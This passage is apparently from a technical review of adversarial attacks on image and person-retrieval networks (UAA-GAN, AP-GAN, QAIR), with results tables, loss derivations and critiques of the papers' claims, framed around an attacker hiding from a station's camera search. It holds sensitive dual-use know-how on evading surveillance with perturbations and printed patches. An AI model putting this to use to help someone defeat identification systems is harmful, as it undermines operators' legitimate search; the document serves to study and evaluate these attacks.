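3. He trains the surrogate with a triplet loss, so that it places the higher-ranked results closer to the query than the lower-ranked ones.

The table shows the success rate with a budget of 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale, K = 16 and at most 200 queries per image. It separates the effect of the surrogate from that of the weighted loss.

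| Images | Random directions, simple count | Surrogate trained on ImageNet, simple count | Stolen surrogate, simple count | Stolen surrogate, weighted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | 1% | 32% | 37% | 69% |
| Online products | 48% | 81% | 84% | 90% |
| Clothing | 31% | 78% | 84% | 92% |

An ordinary ImageNet network gives most of the benefit of the stolen one. Stealing the network takes 1,111 queries, which is about one per image for an attacker with 1,000 images to hide, but an attacker with a single image still needs all 1,111. That attacker would do better to download a public network.

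A high success rate also doesn't guarantee that the results are wrong, since other true matches can replace the original ones. On the bird images, the attack counted as successful for 69% of queries, but 56% of the altered queries still had a true match in the first 16 results. The attack was more effective on the clothing set, which has far fewer pictures of each item, and only 4.4% of queries had a true match in the first 10 results.

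In the best-known result, *QAIR* reports a 98% success rate against Bing Visual Search on 1,000 random ImageNet images, with an average of 33 queries per image. This shows that in 2021 an outsider could displace a commercial search engine's results with few queries. It is weaker evidence about person search, because the images were general photographs and success again meant only that the original results no longer appeared. A web index also holds vast numbers of pictures that could replace those results, whereas a camera network's gallery may hold only a few thousand people.

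### Which attack fits a closed surveillance system

| Attack | Needed in preparation | Needed for each new image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White-box (PIRE, Self Metric Attack) | nothing | target's weights, many gradient steps |
| Semi-white-box (UAA-GAN, AP-GAN) | target's weights, unlabelled images | one pass through the generator |
| Partly known target (*Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*) | nothing | target's convolutional layers, many gradient steps |
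| Query-based (*QAIR*) | a surrogate, public or stolen with 1,111 queries | ranked results for dozens of queries |
| Transfer from a surrogate | a surrogate, images to train on | no access to the target |

An outsider attacking a station's camera network can't download its model or browse its gallery, and only the operators submit queries. He therefore can't use white-box attacks or attacks that have to submit the same image dozens of times. He also can't edit the query image, because it comes straight from a camera. Zhao and colleagues give this as their reason for turning from whole-image perturbations to patches.

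The attacker can still train a generator on a surrogate model, print its output, and hope that it transfers to the target model. The semi-white-box results of UAA-GAN and AP-GAN are then an upper estimate of how well this will work, since in those experiments the generator trained against the same network it later attacked.

The attacker would have more access in two situations. If the system runs a public model without further training, he can download the same weights, which is exactly the semi-white-box setting. If he has an operator's account, he can submit the queries that *QAIR* requires, although anyone reading the system's logs would notice 1,111 searches with unrelated pictures.

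## UAA-GAN: faint changes across the whole query image

UAA-GAN stands for Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks with Generative Adversarial Networks. It suits the semi-white-box attacker, and "unsupervised" means the training images need no labels.

### One image through the generator

In this example, the query is a 256 by 128 pixel crop of the man at the station entrance, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues designed the generator as a chain of convolutional layers. Each layer slides small filters over its input, and each filter produces one grid of responses.

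1. The encoder shrinks the image. Its three layers have 8, 16 and 32 filters, each 3 by 3. The last two layers move their filters two positions at a time, which halves the height and width at each layer. The result is 32 grids of 64 by 32 values.
2. Four residual blocks process the grids without changing their size. A residual block adds its input to its output, so its two layers only have to learn a correction, which speeds up training.
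3. The decoder enlarges the grids twice, with a convolutional layer after each enlargement. A final layer with 3 filters then gives one number for every pixel and colour. Zhao and colleagues avoided the common "deconvolution" layer because it often leaves a checkerboard pattern.
4. Clipping keeps each of these numbers within the budget: δ = clip(G(x), −ε, ε), with ε = 0.1.
5. Addition gives the altered query, with a second clip to keep it a valid image: x̃ = clip(x + δ, 0, 1).

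If a pixel value is 0.40 and the generator outputs a change of 0.17, clipping reduces the change to 0.10 and the new value is 0.50. Adding a change of 0.08 to a value of 0.95 would give 1.03, so the result is capped at 1.00.

Based on its filter counts, this network has about 86,000 weights, compared with more than 20 million in ResNet50, so altering a query takes less computation than extracting its feature vector.

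During training, the altered image also goes to the discriminator and the target network. The discriminator has three layers of 4 by 4 filters, each halving the height and width. One last filter turns their output into a grid of local scores, which the discriminator averages and rescales to a single score between 0 and 1. Each local score depends on only part of the image, so the discriminator probably responds more to unnatural texture than to whether the whole image makes sense. The target network computes feature vectors for the original and altered queries.

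### Three losses for one generator

The generator minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = L_GAN + λ_r L_recon + λ_m L_attack.

L_GAN is the generator's least-squares loss, (D(x̃) − 1)². L_recon, the reconstruction loss, measures how much the pixels have changed. L_attack measures how far the feature vector still has to move. For person re-identification, Zhao and colleagues set λ_r to 8 and λ_m to 0.05.

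The UAA-GAN paper describes the reconstruction loss as the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared change, but its formula, ‖x̃ − x‖₂, leaves out the averaging. For a crop with 98,304 pixel values, the formula gives a number about 314 times as large. If every value changes by 0.02, the root-mean-square error is 0.02 and adds 0.16 to the objective, while the formula gives 6.3 and adds 50. With the formula, the attack loss would be far too small to matter, so training probably used the root-mean-square error.

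Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator on each batch. The attack loss backpropagates to the generator through the target network, whose weights stay fixed. Training runs for 500 epochs, with initial learning rates of 0.004 for the discriminator and 0.001 for the generator.

### The attack loss as a reversed triplet loss

The attack loss is

L_attack = max(d(f(x), f(x′)) + m − d(f(x), f(x̃)), 0),

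where x′ is the furthest image from x in the batch and m is 1. Zhao and colleagues call x′ a neighbour of the query, but without labels the method can't tell a match from a stranger. In a batch of 256 people's images, the furthest one will almost always show someone else.

In this version of the triplet loss, x′ replaces the matching image and the altered query replaces the non-matching image. The loss reaches zero only when the altered query is farther from the original than every other image in the batch, by at least 1.

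If the furthest image is at distance 0.9 and the altered query has moved by 0.3, the loss is 1.6. The loss falls to 0.7 once the query has moved by 1.2, and it reaches zero only at 1.9.

x′ is meant to set a target distance that adapts to the image. Zhao and colleagues reason that too large a target would spoil the picture and too small a target would leave the attack weak. But the generator has no influence on the distance from x to x′, so neither that distance nor m affects the gradient while the loss is above zero. During that time, the loss pushes the altered query as far away as possible, and x′ only determines when the pushing stops.

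Whether the loss can ever reach zero depends on the length of the feature vectors. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so with m = 1 the loss can reach zero only if the furthest image in the batch is within a distance of 1, which would be unusual. In *Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning*, Wu, Manmatha and colleagues (2017) show that nearly all pairs of points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 are about √2 (1.41) apart. With 128 numbers per vector, the standard deviation of these distances is only about 0.06. They report that learned feature vectors behave much the same way. If the furthest image is at 1.41, the altered query would have to reach a distance of 2.41, which is more than the maximum of 2.

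The limit is tighter for some of the landmark networks that Zhao and colleagues attacked. Two of them use generalised-mean (GeM) pooling, which Radenović, Tolias and Chum (2017) introduced in *Fine-tuning CNN Image Retrieval with No Human Annotation*. These two networks produce vectors of length 1 with no negative numbers, so before any further transformation the vectors can be at most 1.41 apart. The loss could then reach zero only if the whole batch lay within 0.41 of the query.

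Zhao and colleagues do not state whether they scale the person feature vectors to length 1. If they do, x′ and m have practically no effect on training, and only the other two losses constrain the generator. If they don't, distances may reach 20 or 30, and a margin of 1 is small compared with that.

The same uncertainty affects how large the perturbations are likely to be. Moving the query one more unit of distance lowers the objective by 0.05, and increasing the root-mean-square change by 0.00625, or 1.6 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, raises it by the same amount. If the vectors have length 1, moving the query the full distance of 2 would therefore offset a root-mean-square change of only about 3 levels, unless the altered image also did better with the discriminator. If they have length 20, the attack loss could offset a larger change than the budget allows.

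### Results on person re-identification

Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet50 and the part-based network MGN separately on Market-1501 and DukeMTMC-reID, then attacked all four resulting networks. As a control, they also tested each network on the same queries with Gaussian noise of "the same noise level" as the perturbations, because any damage to an image might make it harder to match.

| Dataset and network | mAP, clean | mAP, noise | mAP, UAA-GAN | Rank-10, clean | Rank-10, noise | Rank-10, UAA-GAN |
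| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market-1501, ResNet50 | 0.722 | 0.537 | 0.010 | 97.1% | 92.0% | 3.0% |
| Market-1501, MGN | 0.870 | 0.826 | 0.116 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 28.3% |
| DukeMTMC-reID, ResNet50 | 0.650 | 0.421 | 0.009 | 93.4% | 83.1% | 5.2% |
| DukeMTMC-reID, MGN | 0.874 | 0.700 | 0.045 | 95.3% | 93.4% | 11.4% |

With ResNet50 trained on Market-1501, the operator at the station would find the man on her first page in about one search in 33. With MGN she would still find him in more than one search in four, even though rank-1 accuracy falls from 94.5% to 12.9%. The attack ruins the ranking in all four cases, but it comes close to removing every true match from the first page only against ResNet50.

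The noise control rules out ordinary image damage as the explanation for most of the drop. Zhao and colleagues write that the noise lowers mAP only slightly, "by around 0.2", but for ResNet50 that is a quarter of the score on Market-1501 and a third on DukeMTMC-reID. Random noise of about 3 levels would be unlikely to do this much harm, which hints that the perturbations were considerably stronger. The evidence is weak, though, because Zhao and colleagues don't explain how they matched the noise level.

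A random control can also separate the effect of a perturbation's position from the effect of its content. Wang and colleagues ran one for their attack, which changes only selected pixels. Random noise at the learned positions did more harm than random noise at random positions, but less than the learned noise. The choice of positions therefore accounts for part of the attack's strength. Zhao and colleagues report no such test for UAA-GAN, whose perturbations are also uneven across the image.

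MGN held up better on both datasets. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because it combines global and local information. *Learning Discriminative Features with Multiple Granularities for Person Re-Identification* (2018) introduced MGN as a network with several branches, and a perturbation has to disturb the features from all of them. The part-based network PCB also resisted the opposite-direction attack of Zheng and colleagues better than a plain ResNet50, which supports the explanation. But MGN was also less affected by random noise, losing only 5% of its mAP on Market-1501 compared with ResNet50's 26%, so some of its advantage may be a lower sensitivity to any disturbance. The generator's loss weights were also the same for both networks, so a generator tuned to MGN might attack it more effectively.

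Zhao and colleagues compare UAA-GAN only with Gaussian noise. Gradient attacks are a more demanding comparison, and UAA-GAN is faster than they are but not stronger. It reduces ResNet50's rank-10 accuracy on Market-1501 to 3.0% with a budget of 25.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, while the opposite-direction attack achieved about the same result with a budget of 16. This comparison is rough because the networks were trained differently.

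The generator was trained on the target datasets' training sets, so the test queries contain new people but the same cameras and backgrounds. The table does not show how much worse an attacker would do with training photographs from other places.

### Landmarks and faces

For landmark search, Zhao and colleagues did test training on unrelated images. They attacked six networks, each combining VGG16 or ResNet101 with one of three kinds of pooling. For each network, they trained one generator on the landmark photographs and another on the 2,000 random ImageNet images. The table gives the average mAP over the six networks.

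| Test set | Clean | Gaussian noise | Generator trained on landmarks | Generator trained on ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford5K | 0.796 | 0.766 | 0.116 | 0.123 |
| Paris6K | 0.843 | 0.837 | 0.263 | 0.281 |

The ImageNet generators were almost as effective as the landmark ones, and more effective on four of the twelve combinations of target and test set. This is good evidence that the generator doesn't need to train on images like the ones it will later alter, at least when the queries are photographs of buildings. Zhao and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the attack can "completely disrupt" retrieval without any domain knowledge of the target, because mAP on Paris6K was still 0.281 and each generator trained against the network it attacked.

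They did not repeat the experiment with person search. A generator trained on ImageNet might work as well there, but person crops are small and look similar. A re-identification network also relies on finer differences than a landmark network does.

For face search, the target was the face recognition network Sphereface. The generator trained on 1,000 images of 50 celebrities, and the test used 480 others from the same collection, FaceScrub. Rank-1 accuracy fell from 71.3% to 21.5% and rank-10 accuracy from 85.0% to 42.4%. More than two searches in five therefore still found the right person in the top ten results, although Zhao and colleagues conclude that the person can hardly be found there. There is no noise control for faces, so some of the drop may come from ordinary image damage. The face generator also had the lowest weight on the attack loss relative to the reconstruction loss, which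 may be one reason it did less harm.

### Removing the discriminator

To find out what the discriminator contributes, Zhao and colleagues trained UAA-G, an otherwise identical version without it. Against VGG16 with GeM pooling on Oxford5K, UAA-G lowered mAP from 0.849 to 0.091, and the full UAA-GAN lowered it to 0.093.

Oxford5K has only 55 queries, so a change of 0.11 in the average precision of a single query would account for this difference. The two versions are equally strong. Backpropagating the attack loss through the target network is enough to train an effective generator, without the adversarial part of the training. This may not hold for every generator, since the discriminator raised the success rate in AdvGAN.

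The discriminator affected how the images looked. Zhao and colleagues describe the perturbations of UAA-G, which has no discriminator, as more abrupt and the images as lower in quality. With the discriminator, the changes appear mostly in textured and salient areas, such as building patterns, edges and parts of the body, and much less in the sky and plain backgrounds. This makes sense if the discriminator responds to local texture, because a faint pattern is harder to see on brickwork than on a clear sky. A plain jacket in a low-resolution crop would have fewer areas where the pattern could be hidden.

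Zhao and colleagues support this difference with a set of example images. They report no measure of image quality for either version, and they compare the two on only one landmark network. For person queries, the experiments don't separate the effect of the discriminator from that of the reconstruction loss, which also keeps the image close to the original.

### Can people see the changes?

Zhao and colleagues call the altered queries nearly identical to the originals. They did not test this with volunteers, so the only support for the claim is the example images in the paper. The budget of 25.5 levels out of 255 is large for this field.

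Several studies have since measured what people notice, though with other attacks and other kinds of images. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared 31 pairs of original and altered photographs. From their ratings, the study estimated that a random viewer would notice a change in a random image 48% of the time at a budget of 8 levels, 78% at 16 and 98% at 32. UAA-GAN's budget is between 16 and 32 levels.

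More recent studies had similar results. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared pairs of face photographs and said which one was altered, or that they were the same. They were right 35% of the time at a budget of 4 levels, about the rate expected from guessing among three choices, but 61% at 8 and 88% at 16. An operator has no original to compare with, so a test with single images is closer to her situation. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged bird photographs one at a time and spotted more than 80% of those altered with a budget of 8.

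However, the budget is only an upper limit. A generator may change most of the image by much less, and visibility also depends on the pattern of the changes. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten participants saw 40 images altered by four attacks, all with a budget of 16, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from the most conspicuous attack and only about 30% of those from each of the two least conspicuous. Every image was altered and participants had to pick half, so these figures rank the attacks but are not detection rates. In a separate test that mixed altered and clean images, participants marked 42% of the images from one of the inconspicuous attacks as altered. A perturbation can therefore be hard to see even at 16 levels, and a discriminator that steers changes towards textured areas may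 well help hide it.

All these participants also knew they were looking for alterations. An operator who expects blurred and badly compressed camera images may accept a crop that a suspicious viewer would reject. Even so, the studies show that perturbations with a budget of 25.5 cannot be assumed to be invisible.

Researchers had doubts about smaller budgets even at the time. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) notes that 16 levels had become the norm for ImageNet and argues that this is enough to change what people see. In one of its examples, the attack erased the curb beside a bobsled. *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (2021) found changes of up to 4 levels hard to perceive but called 16 "relatively visible".

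Later generators for re-identification have kept the basic design. *Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification* (2024) and *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion* (2025) both add the generator's output to the query under a fixed budget, and train the generator to succeed against networks it has not seen, where UAA-GAN is weaker. *Modality Unified Attack for Omni-Modality Person Re-Identification* (2025) still trains with a discriminator but uses a budget of 8 levels, compared with UAA-GAN's 25.5. Zhao and colleagues ran every experiment at 25.5, so they did not measure how many true matches UAA-GAN would leave on the first page at 8. The gradient attacks suggest that 8 levels can be enough with full access to a ResNet50, but MGN kept a true match on the first page in 28% of searches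 even at 25.5.

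## AP-GAN: patches confined to a mask

UAA-GAN can change every pixel of the query image, so an attacker needs access to the image file to use it. AP-GAN (adversarial patch generative adversarial network) changes only the pixels inside a mask, an area that a sticker on a jacket or car door could cover. Zhao and colleagues published it in GeoInformatica, online in August 2020 and in print in 2022, and tested it on images of landmarks, people and vehicles. They envisioned printed stickers but tested the patches only digitally, by pasting them into image files.

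### Replacing the pixels under the mask

The mask m is a grid the size of the image, with ones where the patch goes and zeros elsewhere. If x is the original query and δ the generator's output, the altered query is

x̃ = clip(x ⊙ (1 − m) + δ ⊙ m, 0, 1),

where ⊙ multiplies the grids pixel by pixel. Outside the patch, m is 0 and the original pixel stays. Inside it, m is 1, so the original pixel disappears and δ takes its place. Suppose a pixel value is 0.70 and the generator outputs 0.20. Outside the mask the value is still 0.70, and inside it becomes 0.20. UAA-GAN would have cut the 0.20 down to its budget of 0.10 and added that to the pixel, giving 0.80.

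The generator has nearly the same design as UAA-GAN's. It receives the whole query, including the part that the patch will hide, and produces a full-size δ, most of which the mask discards. Each query therefore gets its own patch, but the shape and position are fixed in advance. In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues put the patch in the centre of the image. They used a square with 200-pixel sides for landmarks, a circle 60 pixels across for people, and a triangle with 80-pixel sides for vehicles. They varied the shape to show that any shape works, but no experiment compares two shapes on the same task.

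Zhao and colleagues set ε to 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, five times UAA-GAN's budget, but it is unclear what this limits. In the paper, δ may not exceed ε inside the mask. Since δ replaces the pixel, this would cap the patch's brightness at 0.5, making it a dark disc on a white shirt with values around 0.9. Yet they call the patches in their example images unobtrusive, and elsewhere they write of adding the patch to the image. If their code adds δ to the original pixel, a value of 0.9 can end up anywhere between 0.4 and 1. On either reading, a pixel can change by half the full range, so a patch may be visible, whereas a whole-image perturbation is not supposed to be.

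### Four losses

The generator minimises

L = L_GAN + λ_c L_content + λ_a L_attack + λ_tv L_tv,

with λ_c = 1, λ_a = 8 and λ_tv = 10. The GAN loss and the attack loss are the same as UAA-GAN's, including the margin of 1. The other two terms are supposed to keep the patch from standing out.

The content loss is the sum of the squared pixel changes, ‖x̃ − x‖². Squaring penalizes large changes disproportionately, so one change of 0.4 adds as much to the loss as sixteen changes of 0.1.

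The total-variation loss compares each pixel with its neighbours to the right and below:

L_tv = Σ √((x̃ᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − x̃ᵢ,ⱼ)² + (x̃ᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − x̃ᵢ,ⱼ)²).

If a pixel is 0.50 and its two neighbours are 0.53 and 0.54, it adds 0.05 to the loss. In a fine checkerboard that alternates between 0.40 and 0.60, every pixel adds 0.28. The loss therefore discourages speckled patterns. Because it covers the whole altered image, it also discourages a hard edge where the patch meets the jacket.

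As with UAA-GAN's reconstruction loss, the printed formula for the content loss probably leaves out an averaging step. A disc 60 pixels across contains about 2,830 pixels, or 8,480 colour values. If each value changed by 0.2, the printed formula would give a loss of 339. With feature vectors of length 1, the altered query can move a distance of at most 2, which can improve the attack loss by at most 16. The content loss would therefore dominate training, and removing it should greatly strengthen the attack. In the experiment, removing it lowered mAP only from 0.117 to 0.110.

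Training took 10 epochs, compared with 500 for UAA-GAN, in batches of 32 landmark photographs or 256 crops of people or vehicles.

### Landmarks: a local patch against a universal perturbation

For landmark search, Zhao and colleagues trained on the same 1,691 unlabelled photographs they had used for UAA-GAN. The square covers 5.1% of a 1,024 by 768 pixel image. They compared AP-GAN with the universal perturbation of Li and colleagues. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), a survey of such attacks, lists that perturbation as the first against image retrieval. The table gives mAP, so lower values mean a stronger attack. MAC stands for max pooling and GeM for generalised-mean pooling.

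| Test set and network | Clean | Universal perturbation | AP-GAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford5K, VGG16-MAC | 0.818 | 0.341 | 0.149 |
| Oxford5K, VGG16-GeM | 0.849 | 0.409 | 0.289 |
| Oxford5K, ResNet101-MAC | 0.769 | 0.317 | 0.413 |
| Oxford5K, ResNet101-GeM | 0.862 | 0.329 | 0.276 |
| Paris6K, VGG16-MAC | 0.788 | 0.239 | 0.126 |
| Paris6K, VGG16-GeM | 0.860 | 0.361 | 0.267 |
| Paris6K, ResNet101-MAC | 0.852 | 0.337 | 0.374 |
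| Paris6K, ResNet101-GeM | 0.907 | 0.265 | 0.295 |

In the paper's table, AP-GAN does worse on ResNet-MAC and, for Paris6K, on ResNet-GeM (0.295 against 0.265), although the text names only ResNet-MAC as an exception. AP-GAN does better in all four comparisons on VGG16 but in only one of four on ResNet101.

I wouldn't read much into the overall score of five to three, because the two attacks work under different limits. The universal perturbation changes every pixel faintly and uses one pattern for all queries, while AP-GAN changes a twentieth of the pixels strongly and generates a new patch for each query. Still, the patch does comparable damage, which is notable for so small an area. UAA-GAN is more similar to AP-GAN because it also attacks each query separately, though it changes the whole image. It is much stronger than the patch, lowering mAP on Oxford5K to 0.093 on VGG16 with GeM pooling,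 compared with 0.289 for AP-GAN.

Max pooling might make a patch attack easier, since one strongly activated cell can set a number in the feature vector. But if the largest value comes from a part of the building beyond the patch's reach, the patch can only raise that number, not lower it. It's unclear from the results which effect matters more, because VGG16 with max pooling was the easiest of the four networks to attack and ResNet101 with max pooling was the hardest.

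On Oxford5K, ResNet101-MAC still returned a true match in the first ten results for 41 of the 55 queries, although Zhao and colleagues write that all four systems were "completely disrupted".

The landmark table gives VGG16-MAC a rank-1 accuracy of 0.009 on Paris6K after the attack. This can't be right, because with 55 queries the smallest possible value above zero is 1/55, or 0.018. The intended value may have been 0.09, which corresponds to five correct queries. The vehicle results contain a more serious error.

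### People

The person experiments use the same four trained networks as UAA-GAN, with the same clean scores, so the results are directly comparable.

| Dataset and network | mAP, clean | mAP, AP-GAN | Rank-10, clean | Rank-10, AP-GAN | Rank-10, UAA-GAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market-1501, ResNet50 | 0.722 | 0.117 | 97.1% | 35.1% | 3.0% |
| Market-1501, MGN | 0.870 | 0.298 | 98.9% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
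| DukeMTMC-reID, ResNet50 | 0.650 | 0.195 | 93.4% | 50.1% | 5.2% |
| DukeMTMC-reID, MGN | 0.874 | 0.313 | 95.3% | 55.9% | 11.4% |

The patch seriously degrades the ranking but doesn't reliably hide anyone. An operator who looks at the first ten results would still find the man in about a third of searches in the attacker's best case, and in more than half of searches with MGN.

The structure of the network helps to explain how a patch can have an effect. In a standard ResNet50, the last feature maps of a 256 by 128 pixel crop are grids of 8 by 4 cells, one for every 32 by 32 pixels. A disc 60 pixels across in the centre of the crop fits inside the four middle cells. If only those four changed, each would have to change eight times as much as in an attack that reaches all 32 to have the same effect after average pooling. A patch can cause larger changes because its pixels may change more.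 It also influences more than four cells, because each cell responds to an area well beyond its own square.

Zhao and colleagues attribute MGN's better resistance to its local features: most of the image is unaltered, so the features from those parts are still good. This is plausible. Suppose the vector has separate parts for the head, torso and legs, and the total distance is the sum of their squared distances. The true match has a squared distance of 0.1 in each part, for a total of 0.3, and a stranger has 0.5 in each, for a total of 1.5. If a patch moves the torso part to a squared distance of 1.2 from both, the totals become 1.4 and 2.2, and the true match still ranks first. To rank the stranger first with the true match's torso distance still at 1.2, the patch would have to bring the stranger's below 0.4, which the attack loss doesn't require.

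This is probably not the main reason, though, because MGN's advantage over ResNet50 was no larger against patches than against changes to the whole image. On Market-1501, MGN's rank-10 accuracy was 18 points higher than ResNet50's under AP-GAN and 25 points higher under UAA-GAN. On DukeMTMC-reID, it was 6 points higher under both. MGN seems to be harder to disturb in general.

### Patch size

Zhao and colleagues repeated the attack on ResNet50 with discs of five sizes. They don't give the size of the person crops, so the areas in the table are based on an assumed crop size of 256 by 128 pixels (32,768 in total), which Zheng and colleagues used for Market-1501.

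| Diameter in pixels | Share of the crop | Market-1501, mAP | Market-1501, rank-10 | DukeMTMC-reID, mAP | DukeMTMC-reID, rank-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no patch | 0% | 0.722 | 97.1% | 0.650 | 93.4% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 0.607 | 93.1% | 0.554 | 88.8% |
| 40 | 3.8% | 0.313 | 68.7% | 0.439 | 81.3% |
| 60 | 8.6% | 0.117 | 35.1% | 0.195 | 50.1% |
| 80 | 15.3% | 0.071 | 21.7% | 0.056 | 15.3% |
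| 100 | 24.0% | 0.017 | 3.5% | 0.022 | 4.8% |

The paper describes the patch as usually covering about 5% of the image. That is right for the landmark square, but the standard disc for people covers 8.6% of a crop of this size. (On a taller crop of 384 by 128 pixels it would be 5.8%.)

The patch has to be 100 pixels across to keep correct matches off the first page of results about as well as UAA-GAN does. At that size, it covers a quarter of the crop and more than three quarters of its width. On a person, that means most of the torso, so an attacker can't disappear from the results by wearing something as small as a badge.

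The linear model from earlier roughly explains why size matters so much. In that model, the effect on the feature vector depends on the sum of the changes over all pixels. Changing 8.6% of the pixels by 0.5 each has the same sum as changing every pixel by 0.043, or 11 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. The disc of 20 pixels is equivalent to only about 1 level, and the disc of 100 pixels to 31 levels, a little above UAA-GAN's budget of 25.5. The comparison fits the two ends of the table well, but it shouldn't be taken further, since a real network is far from linear over changes of this size.

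### What each loss contributes

The next experiment removed one loss at a time, with a disc of 60 pixels and ResNet50 as the target.

| Version | Market-1501, mAP | Market-1501, rank-10 | DukeMTMC-reID, mAP | DukeMTMC-reID, rank-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No patch | 0.722 | 97.1% | 0.650 | 93.4% |
| All four losses | 0.117 | 35.1% | 0.195 | 50.1% |
| Without content loss | 0.110 | 34.1% | 0.191 | 49.5% |
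| Without total-variation loss | 0.102 | 31.6% | 0.161 | 44.5% |
| Without attack loss | 0.628 | 94.6% | 0.621 | 93.1% |

The attack loss accounts for nearly all of the attack's strength. The total-variation loss weakens the attack slightly, and the content loss hardly weakens it at all. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these two losses control how natural the patch looks, but they measured only retrieval scores here, which don't test that part of their conclusion.

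The AP-GAN experiments don't include a version without the GAN loss. UAA-GAN was equally strong with and without its discriminator, but we can't tell from the AP-GAN experiments whether the same is true for patches, or whether the discriminator makes them less noticeable.

Varying the weights had less effect than varying the size, except that halving the weight of the attack loss from 8 to 4 raised mAP on Market-1501 from 0.117 to 0.359. Doubling it from 8 to 16 lowered mAP only to 0.101, and doubling the weight of the total-variation loss to 20 raised it to 0.166. Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. With content weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, mAP was 0.110, 0.121, 0.117 and 0.139. It didn't rise steadily with the weight, so a gap of 0.01 between two versions means little.

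### How much is just covering?

A patch hides part of the picture whatever its pattern. If the network relies on a logo on the man's jacket, a blank sticker over the logo would also make him harder to find. UAA-GAN's evaluation included a random-noise control, but AP-GAN's had no equivalent, such as a grey disc or one of random colours.

The version trained without the attack loss comes closest to isolating the effect of replacing the pixels. Its generator was not trained to mislead the target network, but mAP on Market-1501 still fell from 0.722 to 0.628. That drop is about 16% of the full attack's, and the corresponding share on DukeMTMC-reID is 6%. So replacing the pixels does some harm by itself, but the adversarial pattern does much more. On Market-1501, a 20-pixel disc with the attack loss did slightly more damage than a 60-pixel disc without it, although the larger disc covers nine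 times the area.

But this version probably understates the effect of covering. Without the attack loss, the generator is rewarded for producing something close to the pixels it replaces, perhaps a slightly smoothed version of the same jacket, which hides less than a sticker of a different colour would.

Results on vehicles suggest that the difference could be large. *Weakly-supervised Part-Attention and Mentored Networks for Vehicle Re-Identification* (2021) tested ordinary occlusion by placing randomly coloured patches, which were not optimised for an attack, on the queries of VeRi-776. The mAP of a standard network fell from 0.772 to 0.545 and its rank-1 accuracy from 95.7% to 75.9%. In two example searches with occluded vehicles, the network failed mainly because it mistook the colour of the obstruction for the texture of the vehicle. A network designed to concentrate on vehicle parts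 lost less mAP, falling from 0.815 to 0.662.

The size of those colour patches is not stated, and they covered vehicles rather than people, so we can't subtract the drop they caused from AP-GAN's results. But that drop does make a fall of 0.2 in mAP under a patch weak evidence of an adversarial effect. On Market-1501, the drop of 0.6 at 60 pixels is too large for covering to explain, given the result from the version without the attack loss. At 100 pixels, the disc hides most of the torso, so covering may account for a larger share of the drop, and only a test with a plain disc of the same size could show how much.

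### The comparison with attacks on classifiers

For person re-identification, Zhao and colleagues compared AP-GAN with three older attacks: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), its iterative version (BIM), and DeepFool. DeepFool tries to find the smallest change that alters the predicted class by estimating where the nearest class boundary lies and moving the image towards it in a few small steps.

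On Market-1501, all three attacks barely hurt ResNet50. Its mAP was 0.598 under FGSM and 0.597 under the other two, compared with 0.117 under AP-GAN. The paper takes this as evidence that attacks designed for classification don't suit retrieval.

That is partly true, since the search doesn't use the training classes. DeepFool is an especially odd choice because it looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, whereas someone attacking a search wants to move the image's features as far as the perturbation budget allows.

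However, the paper doesn't state the budget for the three attacks, and it was probably very small. Zheng and colleagues ran FGSM and BIM on a similar ResNet50 with a clean mAP of 0.703:

| Budget ε (scale 0 to 255) | mAP, FGSM | mAP, BIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.623 | 0.618 |
| 4 | 0.473 | 0.430 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.186 |
| 16 | 0.057 | 0.078 |

In the AP-GAN paper, FGSM removed 17% of the network's mAP. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, it removed 11% at a budget of 2 levels and 33% at 4. The AP-GAN paper's baselines therefore appear to have used a budget of 2 to 4 levels. At 16 levels, both baselines would have beaten AP-GAN's standard patch, even though they optimize the wrong objective.

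AP-GAN's lead is also much smaller on DukeMTMC-reID, where BIM lowered ResNet50's mAP to 0.232 and AP-GAN lowered it to 0.195.

Even with a fair budget, this would compare a patch with changes to the whole image. A gradient attack on the feature distance itself, inside the same mask and with the same ε, would be the informative test. Bai and colleagues described such an attack for whole images in 2019, and restricting it to a mask only requires setting the gradient to zero elsewhere. AP-GAN's generator finds effective patches quickly, but without that test we don't know how close they come to the best possible patch of that size.

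### The vehicle result

AP-GAN's test on vehicles used VeRi-776 and a network called open-VehicleReID, named after its public code. The patch was a triangle with 80-pixel sides, which covered about 4% of the image if the crops were 256 by 256 pixels. The reported scores are below, next to those for ResNet50 on Market-1501.

| | mAP | Rank-1 | Rank-5 | Rank-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VeRi-776, clean | 0.747 | 0.948 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
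| VeRi-776, AP-GAN | 0.117 | 0.156 | 0.278 | 0.351 |
| Market-1501, ResNet50, clean | 0.722 | 0.895 | 0.955 | 0.971 |
| Market-1501, ResNet50, AP-GAN | 0.117 | 0.156 | 0.278 | 0.351 |

All four scores after the attack are identical to three decimal places in both experiments, even though the images, networks and patch shapes differ. A coincidence is very unlikely, and someone most likely copied the row from one table into the other.

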